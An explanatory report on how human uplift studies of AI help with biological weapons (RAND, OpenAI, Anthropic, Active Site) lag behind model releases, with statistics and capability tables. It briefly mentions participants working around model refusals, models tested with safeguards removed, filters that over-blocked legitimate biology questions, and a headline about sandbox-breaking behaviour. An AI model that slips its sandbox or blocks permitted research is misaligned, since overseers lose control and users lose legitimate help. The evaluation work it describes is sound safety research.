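# Evidence lag: slow human uplift studies and fast AI model releases

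## What an uplift study is, and why its results arrive late

A human uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Researchers have used the method to study software development, legal work, customer service and medicine. In AI safety, they use it to test whether a model helps people do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or doing the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. Governments and AI developers consult the results when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

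These studies take months to prepare, run and publish, while the leading developers release new models every few weeks or months. The latest published study has therefore probably tested a model that others have already overtaken. The evidence lag is the time between the release of the newest model a study tested and the date someone uses the study's result.

### What the studies measure

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a human uplift study as one that measures how much access to an AI system, or use of it, changes human performance on a task relative to a control group. The paper reports interviews with 16 people who had run such studies or were running one. It acknowledges that "uplift" is slightly misleading, since some studies find no improvement. Institutions also use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized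 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute reserves it for help to people with harmful aims, while OpenAI rarely uses it and, when it does, means a difference between two versions of a model.

A simple uplift study has two arms. Suppose researchers recruit 100 volunteers and give each an afternoon to repair a fault in an unfamiliar computer program. They randomly assign 50 to the treatment arm, where participants may use an AI model, and 50 to the control arm, where participants work without it but usually keep ordinary internet access. Random assignment makes this a randomized controlled trial (RCT). Because chance alone decides who gets the model, the two groups should be alike on average in skill and motivation, so the researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model. If 20 people succeed with AI and 10 without it, the success rates are 40% and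 20%. The uplift is 20 percentage points, and the risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) is 2. Both numbers are useful, because 2 successes against 1 would also give a risk ratio of 2 but an uplift of only 2 points.

Chance also makes the result imprecise. With 50 people in each arm, the usual 95% confidence interval around that 20-point uplift runs from under 3 points to over 37. Real studies are often about this size, with a median of 110 participants among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many volunteers, and recruiting them takes longer.

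A benchmark is much quicker to run. Evaluators score the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and they can repeat this whenever a new model comes out. No human users take part, though, so the score doesn't show what people could do with the model's help. Righetti, writing for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model. In early 2025 it outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it remained unclear whether a novice using it could do the laboratory work. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous output from a model, does involve people. However, it normally has no control arm, so nobody can tell how much of a tester's success came from the model and how much from the tester's own knowledge.

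### From a result to a forecast

Developers and governments set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said stronger safeguards are due. Many thresholds refer to what people can do with a model's help, which uplift studies measure. The control arm gives forecasters the success rate of people without AI, which experts may disagree about widely before it is measured. The treatment arm shows how much a model of known capability adds. Forecasters then estimate how much more capable models must become before the uplift reaches the threshold, and how long developers will take to get there. Righetti reports that several people revised their estimates of current risk somewhat downwards after Active Site's laboratory trial of 153 novices.

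The date matters because safeguards take time to build. Righetti thinks the classifiers developers use to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A developer that waits for a trial to show that models have crossed the threshold will start that work too late, so it has to act on a forecast.

### The four parts of the lag

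Write r for the release date of the newest model that a study tested, and t for the date on which someone uses the result. The evidence lag is then

L(t) = t − r.

The interval divides into the time before fieldwork, the fieldwork, the analysis and publication, and the time that the result stays in use.

Before fieldwork, researchers design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. According to Righetti, four people worked full-time on the Active Site trial for over a year. Much of this preparation does not depend on which model the participants will use, so a team that picks its models just before fieldwork can keep preparation from adding much to the lag, even if the whole project is long.

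If the developer updates the model during fieldwork, participants in the same arm receive different treatments and the comparison loses its meaning. Researchers can prevent this by keeping everyone on one version, but that version ages as the fieldwork goes on. Four new frontier models launched during the Active Site trial. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, which is too short for a trial that takes many weeks.

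Analysis can mean reading hundreds of pages of conversations to find where a model gave wrong advice. Security and commercial secrecy then delay some results and keep others from being published. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine were public, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three. Even the Paskov study, which relied on interviews and involved no laboratory, came out in March 2026, about seven months after its last interviews.

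The lag keeps growing after a result is published, until another result replaces it. Researchers have little control over this stage, and it can easily become the longest. If a team starts fieldwork two months after a model's release, spends two months on it and needs four more to publish, its result has a lag of eight months at publication. If the next comparable trial appears six months later, people will by then be relying on evidence about a fourteen-month-old model.

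### How far the models move in the meantime

Months are a crude measure of staleness, since what matters is how much better the models have become. The research institute Epoch AI publishes an index that puts a number on this, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. The scale is arbitrary. As Globaia, a site that charts the data, explains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by definition, and only the distance between two models carries meaning. The capability gap of a study at date t is

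G(t) = best ECI available at t − best ECI that the study tested.

The leader of the index changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026, and the median leader since then has stayed first for about seven weeks, less than the eight weeks of fieldwork in the Active Site trial. Epoch counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, and says that several of the leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

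The rate of improvement is a steadier guide than the number of leaders. Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found a rise of about 15 points a year from April 2024, up from about 8 before. At 14 or 15 points a year, a lag of eight months means a gap of 9 to 10 points. Epoch AI describes an 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

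The frontier moves in steps, so the gap on a given day can differ noticeably from the average. The table shows the gap, calculated from Epoch's September scores, for a hypothetical trial whose newest and best model was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150.

| Date of use | Best model available | ECI | Lag (days) | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 61 | 0.3 |
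| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 103 | 3.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 126 | 5.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 182 | 6.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 210 | 8.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 259 | 11.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 306 | 12.5 |

Exactly eight months after GPT-5's release the gap stood at 8.6 points, and sixteen days later it was 11.7.

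Newer figures suggest that ten points for eight months may now be too low. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5*, updated since Epoch's September analysis, gives a best score of 173 for any model. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second when Anthropic released it in November 2025, but it now ranks 61st of 240 on that page, with 152 points. A trial with Opus 4.5 as its best model would thus have a gap of 21 points after roughly a year. New models also keep reaching the top. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* reported on 19 November 2026 that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's recent Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had just passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis.

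Epoch AI refits all ECI scores together whenever new results come in, so the same model can have different scores in different editions. In the data behind the count of 17 leaders, GPT-5.5 Pro was narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5, but in the September data the order is reversed. The two scores used to calculate a gap should therefore come from the same edition. Epoch also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. More fundamentally, the ECI measures general capability, and nobody has a fixed rate for converting its points into percentage points of uplift on a laboratory task. Righetti observes that benchmark scores in different fields appear highly correlated, which supports treating the gap as a rough guide to how out of date a study is, but not as a precise measure.

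Suppose that a study tested the best model of its day, released on date r with score C, and that the frontier rises at v points a year. If uplift will reach the threshold at score C*, the threshold date is r + (C* − C)/v. A forecaster who treats the finding as a fact about the models available on the day of publication will count from that day instead of r. The forecast will then be late by exactly the lag at publication, eight months in the example above, whatever the value of v. Forecasters can avoid this error by counting from the release date, but only if the researchers say precisely which models they tested.

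### Two ways in which a result goes stale

The more obvious problem is that the model has changed. A newer model may give correct advice where the older one made mistakes, so a trial that found little uplift with the older model cannot rule out a large uplift now. Evaluators can get some idea of the difference between the models by running benchmarks on both, which takes far less time than another trial.

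An RCT measures a model together with its users' skill in working with it, and that skill changes in ways benchmarks cannot detect. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies confuse the question "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?" with the question of how well people would do some years after a launch, with far more practice. Safety decisions usually depend on the second question. Righetti adds that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial with no lag could therefore still understate what a model will eventually let people do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study's findings as information about one configuration of model, users and task.

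The control arm changes as well. It is meant to show what people can do without AI, but AI tools have spread into everyday work, and participants can often use a model without permission. In the example of the 100 volunteers, 40% succeeded with AI and 20% without. Suppose a repeat a year later finds 60% and 40%, because the new model is better and the control arm's ordinary tools now include some AI. The uplift is still 20 points and the risk ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.5, although many more people in both arms can do the task. If the task is dangerous, that is a worse situation, but neither measure of uplift would show it.

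Whether a stale result is too low or too high therefore depends on what the decision-maker needs to know. An old trial will generally underestimate how many people could succeed with today's AI. It could underestimate or overestimate the difference between people with the latest model and people with ordinary tools, depending on which arm has improved more. Capability thresholds often don't settle which estimate is needed, because many don't specify whether the comparison group already has AI assistance. Researchers also can't always replace a stale result by running the trial again. METR's productivity trials with software developers, for example, eventually lost a usable control arm.

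## Weapons-planning trials, from RAND and OpenAI in 2024 to developers' system cards

In the last week of January 2024, the policy research institute RAND and the developer OpenAI each published a controlled comparison of people planning a biological attack with and without a language model. Participants in both studies wrote plans or answered questions and did no laboratory work. Developers have since built shorter trials of this kind into their release procedures. This brings the evidence lag close to zero when the results are published, but the groups are very small and the tasks are narrow.

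### RAND's teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which teams of three researchers played malicious groups. Each of four scenarios had three teams, randomly assigned so that one had only the internet, one also had a model labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Each of the 12 teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

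Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (without flaws). RAND then combined the biological score B and the operational score O into a viability score:

V = √(B × O).

This formula, the geometric mean, lowers the score of a plan that is strong on one side and weak on the other, because an attack needs both. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37. The ordinary average would be 2.88.

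Teams with a model scored slightly worse on average (3.30) than teams without one (3.52). The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly two times in three. Teams using LLM A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams and teams using LLM B scored 0.56 below, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached the part of the scale labelled "satisfactory".

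With so few teams, a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The published t-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point, but would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a change of 0.22 points.

Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND gave three extra teams a model and one of the same scenarios. Two teams, whose members had little experience of biology or language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored 5.24, the best of all 15. Fewer experts graded its plan, and the plan did not go through the graders' final discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team's score appears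 to have come mainly from careful reading of scientific papers and very little from the model.

LLM A also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. Mouton and colleagues did not test either model with its safeguards removed, so their null result applies to what an outsider could get from two public products that summer, which is less than the underlying models could do.

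### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI recruited individuals and gave them much less time. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone attempted five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it, in a supervised session of up to five hours.

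Specialists from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no improvement in innovation, time taken, or how hard participants found the tasks.

The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to work around its refusals. The difference between the two groups' gains therefore mixes the effects of expertise and safeguards.

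OpenAI described the uplift as at most mild, and none of the differences was statistically significant after it corrected for multiple comparisons. Testing dozens of differences will make some look significant by chance, so the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used requires stronger evidence for each one. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that critics objected to the correction because the results would have been significant without it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. OpenAI also argued that ordinary significance testing suits this field badly, because it guards against false alarms while a missed danger may do far more harm.

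OpenAI kept the sample small partly because each new trial exposes more people to dangerous information. The same risk makes outdated results harder to replace, since the obvious way to do that is to repeat the trial with new volunteers.

### How old the models were

Mouton and colleagues did not name the two models they used, to avoid shaping readers' views of the risk of particular products. They say both were available in summer 2023, and the chats they quote date from 16 August to 22 September. RAND published on 25 January 2024, so the newer model was at least four months old by then. If neither was newer than GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, the lag was over ten months.

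OpenAI identified its model more precisely. The standard version in its study was equivalent to gpt-4-0613, the GPT-4 snapshot dated 13 June 2023. The study came out on 31 January 2024, 232 days after the snapshot and 323 days after GPT-4's first release.

These lags mattered little at the time. GPT-4 still led Epoch AI's index when OpenAI published, so the capability gap was close to zero. The same lag in 2026 would leave a wide gap. Mouton and colleagues foresaw the problem, writing that attack planning was beyond the models of summer 2023 but that they had not measured how far beyond, so the next generation might or might not be capable of it.

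Later evidence has overturned the claim that models give planners no meaningful help, but participants in the trials published since still haven't produced workable plans. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that three models available in 2024 could already give accurate technical guidance, and that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security. The study was based on conversations with the models and had no control arm, so it did not measure uplift. In a 2026 Anthropic trial that did, biologists using Claude Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than biologists with only the internet, though none wrote a complete one.

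### Fitting a trial into a release

Developers publish a system card with each major model, which reports test results and safety judgments. Anthropic's cards report planning trials most regularly. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, describes the trial Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

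Such a trial can be quick because the task, rubric and participants can be ready in advance, leaving only the sessions and grading to do once the model is available. Expert grading can still be slow, as RAND found when it brought eight experts together for two days. RAND has since developed an automated grader, described in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, which matched human experts in preliminary tests.

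To test Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a virology protocol, and reported a 1.97-fold uplift over the internet alone. It repeated the task for later models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical failures", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Participants had 16 hours of working time, spread over three days for Mythos Preview and four for Opus 4.5.

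| Group | Size | Mean critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The control group for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was the same six people, who had only the internet. Another 11 people were the control group for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. No group's average came near that, and even the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two failures.

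The Mythos Preview trial had 28 human participants. Secondary accounts give 33, the sum of its four groups, but that total includes five runs of the model without a human user. Only 18 of the 28 people were in the comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet alone. A trial with groups of 12 and six has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation between participants.

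The accounts also differ on the average scores, given as fractions of full marks. One gives 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the control group, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, gives a control score of 0.27. The card charts both control groups, so the accounts may be quoting different ones. If 0.27 is from the Opus 4.5 trial, the biologists using Opus 4.5 averaged about 0.53. In that case, the assisted score rose to 0.64 in the Mythos Preview trial while the ratio fell from 1.97 to 1.7, and a reader who followed only the ratio would think the newer model helped less. The control groups had 11 and six people, so the difference between their scores could also be chance.

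### Carrying results from one model to the next

Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials on an earlier snapshot, with safeguards removed, from the same development process as the released model, because these trials take longer than automated tests. It then compared the two versions' automated scores and concluded that their risk-relevant capabilities were comparable. In effect, it used the uplift measured on the snapshot as the estimate for the released model.

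This step depends on the assumption that two versions with similar automated scores would give people similar help, and Anthropic's figures give some reason to doubt that. On two long automated virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91. Yet biologists using Mythos Preview made a third fewer critical failures than those using Opus 4.6. Part of that difference may be chance, because the groups were small, and a third automated test separated the two models more clearly (0.574 against 0.483). Still, when scores are near a test's maximum, two models can score about the same but differ in how much they help users.

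An earlier snapshot can also be more capable than the released model. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the system card Anthropic published with those models in November 2026, notes that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. AI research is a different capability from weapons planning, but the example shows that it isn't obvious in advance whether testing an early snapshot will overstate or understate the released model's abilities.

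Anthropic has also carried judgments over between separately released models. Its policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use known weapons, and CB-2 if it can significantly help expert teams develop new ones with potential for far greater harm. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic said the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept the older model below CB-2. Comparing neighbouring models is reasonable when the differences between them are small, but a chain of such comparisons can hide a large total change, particularly if evaluators check only whether each new model is much better than the last.

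The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, describes a trial with a different design. In the passages Zvi quotes, teams using the model had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, with 16 participants in each. Graders then estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time estimates rest on expert judgment of what people would have done unaided, whereas the earlier trials measured this with a control group. The quoted passages don't specify which snapshot of the model was tested.

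Other leading developers have published far fewer uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison listed none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It presumably counted only tests of current models, since OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study 18 months earlier. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) and Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro (2025) include biology benchmarks. These have no lag when developers run them on the released model, but they don't measure uplift.

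### What a few days can show

A planning trial tests whether people can find, understand and organise information. If an assisted group writes much better plans than a control group, the model has helped with that part of the work, and the developer learns this before release. Repeating the task with each new model also gives a trend, though only a rough one because the conditions change. Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than users of the older Opus 4.5, but Anthropic warns that some differences may come from the extra calendar day that the Opus 4.5 group had.

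Failure in such a trial is weaker evidence. Somebody who can't write a workable protocol in 16 hours might manage it in three months, with time to check the model's claims and learn from mistakes. The time limit probably mattered little for the tasks in the OpenAI study, since 98 of the 100 participants finished and the median time was about three hours. But those tasks were short by design, and the model had no browsing or data-analysis tools. The choice of participants also matters. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, while its virology trial recruited people with doctorates, whose unaided performance is presumably higher.

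Anthropic stresses that a large gap would remain between having a perfect written protocol and carrying it out, because some procedures are hard even for experts. A rubric for grading written plans can't measure that gap. Active Site's laboratory trial tested whether participants could carry out lab procedures, but it took far longer than the planning trials.

A developer can finish a short written trial before a model's release date, but a null result provides little evidence about what a determined group could do over a year.

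### Reporting and the hidden lag

Some of these trials do not report enough to calculate the lag. OpenAI gave the exact model version, but RAND withheld the names of its models, and Anthropic said that it had used an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview without giving the snapshot's date. When others quote a snapshot's result under the name of the released model, readers cannot tell that an earlier version was tested.

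McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Among other things, developers should state:

- the exact model version they tested, and which safeguards were active during the test;
- how they drew out the model's abilities;
- what results would have changed their conclusion;
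- their predictions about near-term performance;
- how long they had to interpret the results before deployment.

The last item addresses the lag directly, since outsiders should know if a developer had two days to read a trial's results. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend that developers leave out details that could help an attacker, show those details to an independent body, and publish a statement from that body.

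STREAM's main criteria cover benchmarks, and its guidance on human uplift studies is in a preliminary appendix. Its summary checklist has no item for the dates of testing. A report on an uplift trial would need to give those dates, the model version, and the evidence for treating a snapshot as equivalent to the released model. STREAM cites Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 as a valuable test whose worth may be limited if third parties can't examine its method.

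*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, makes a similar complaint about a later card. The review agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but notes that the decision depended heavily on the judgment of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. It also criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although the company gave outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks. Zvi, writing about Mythos 5.2, also accepts the CB-2 decision but asks what score would have changed it. Without an answer, a better result on the next model can always be called a modest improvement.

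### Classifying a model before the evidence is in

A developer can avoid waiting for a trial by treating a model as dangerous until there is evidence to the contrary. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, which it released with ASL-3 safeguards, the stronger tier its policy requires for models that may help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) records that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached that level of capability.

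OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It classified the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines "High".

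Under this policy, a trial that arrives eight months late can no longer delay the safeguards, because they are already in place. It can only help to decide whether to relax them. The policy also doesn't depend on a small trial detecting an effect, which would have been difficult in either of the 2024 studies.

The price is legitimate work that the safeguards block. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, H the expected harm from releasing it without safeguards if it has, and C the cost of blocked use. Ignoring the chance that the safeguards fail, precaution is worthwhile when

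p × H > C, or p > C/H.

Since H could include mass casualties, even a small p may be enough to justify precaution. However, nobody has a good estimate of H, and critics can reasonably reply that an argument that works for any sufficiently large H would justify blocking almost anything. The size of C therefore matters too, and there is some evidence about it.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, combined the underlying model of Mythos 5 with strict biology and cybersecurity filters. The filters diverted some biology questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), called the range of diverted questions "sometimes comically" broad. Two months after the release, Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred dual-use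 work such as virology and toxicology. If people asked the same kinds of question before and after the change, most of the earlier blocks had stopped requests that Anthropic later decided to allow.

The filters have since become more precise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing of Fable 5.2 produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, and that by Anthropic's own account the safeguards are equally robust. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, and Opus 5 answers them instead. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos through a verification programme. This may do little for a student or an independent researcher.

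Most of these losses look recoverable. A blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model, and a developer can loosen a filter within weeks. If false positives fall without weakening the filters, C falls too, and precaution becomes worthwhile at a lower p. A harmful release is much harder to undo, particularly when the developer publishes the model's weights and anyone can remove the safeguards. Early classification therefore seems better for closed models near the threshold, provided the developer keeps measuring how much legitimate work the filters block.

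But it doesn't show the size of the uplift, which forecasters still need to know. Nor has Anthropic applied it to the higher threshold. Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities by default, but decides on CB-2 from the evidence. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic called its finding that the model remained below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The review of Mythos 5.1 warns that slow evaluations by human experts may become impractical or outdated as models improve. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had introduced since 28 May 2026.

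## Active Site's laboratory trial of 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to an equipped biology laboratory for eight weeks, and gave half of them AI models as well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that the models did not significantly raise the share of people who completed the main tasks. The paper came out six months after the last session, and by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models than any the participants had used.

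### How the trial worked

The team recruited adults in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 81% were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so the group was not typical of the public. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the treatment arm and 76 to the control arm.

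Both arms could use the ordinary internet, including search engines, YouTube and open textbooks. The treatment arm could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. Firewalls blocked the control arm from every known AI tool, including the AI summaries on search pages. Four of the 76 people in the control arm later reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

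The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They attempted five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which models the main path from a known genetic sequence to a virus. The team used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so the products of different tasks could not combine into anything harmful.

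Participants knew what each task had to produce but received no instructions for producing it. They had to work out which materials and equipment they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked, but could not study at home or ask other people for help, in the laboratory or online. The organisers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

Scientists scored the samples without knowing which arm they came from. The team registered its primary outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the participants started. It later replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes and, after the fieldwork, lowered the pass mark for virus production. It made both changes before the analysts knew who had been in which arm, so neither could have been a deliberate attempt to favour one arm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry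 body set up by leading AI developers, was one of the trial's three funders. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### What the participants achieved

Four of the 77 people in the treatment arm (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The table gives the success rates for each task. The p-values are one-sided, testing only for better performance in the treatment arm.

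| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
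| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded at cell culture with AI and 40 of 64 without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This result calls for caution because excluding people who dropped out can unbalance randomized groups. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, because they said each measured a distinct skill. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used in its 2024 study would have required a p-value below 0.0125 for four secondary outcomes.

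People with AI also succeeded at cell culture sooner. Half of them had done so after about 31 days, compared with about 45 days for half of the control arm. Averaged over the whole study period, the AI users were about six days faster. AI users who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the control arm.

The treatment arm was also ahead on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The treatment arm was ahead at 21 of them, and behind only at the final step of molecular cloning. Active Site's summary for general readers lists 17 steps, with the treatment arm ahead at 16. The steps are not independent evidence, because the same people appear at every step and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. A few able or persistent people in one arm could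 therefore put it ahead at many steps. A statistical model that treated each person's furthest step as a single result gave probabilities of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI users tended to get further.

### The pooled estimate

With so few completions, the primary outcome alone could say little. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which they chose after the trial. In outline, the model is

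log-odds of success for person i on task j = a_j + u_i + b_j × T_i.

Here a_j reflects how easy the task is, u_i is the person's general skill, T_i is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the others, and b_j is the effect of AI on the task. The model assumes that the five effects are similar, as if they came from a common distribution. The estimate for a task with few successes, such as RNA quantification, therefore draws on data from the other tasks and moves towards the average.

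The model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind attempted by new participants (0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that AI provides any benefit on such a task is 85.5%. The most likely reading is a modest benefit, but the interval for a typical task runs from about a quarter fewer successes with AI to more than two and a half times as many.

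The raw risk ratio for the core sequence is 0.79, whereas the pooled estimate of 1.42 points in the opposite direction. The raw ratio is based on nine successful people, while the model also uses hundreds of results on single tasks. How far to trust the model depends on whether the effects are similar across tasks, and the data provide little evidence about that. A version that treated the effects as unrelated predicted the results almost as well (a score of −310.8 against −309.0, where higher is better). The alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks, so 1.42 is more dependable as an average than as an estimate for any one task.

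### Why a real effect could have gone unnoticed

The organisers planned for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected if it existed. They assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the treatment arm would complete the core sequence. Reaching that power required about 75 people in each arm, and they recruited that many.

The 18.8% came from pilot work on the separate tasks, which suggested control-arm success rates of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for molecular cloning and 42% for virus production. The planners assumed that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production, with a correlation of 0.40. That gives

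0.585 × [0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58)] ≈ 0.188.

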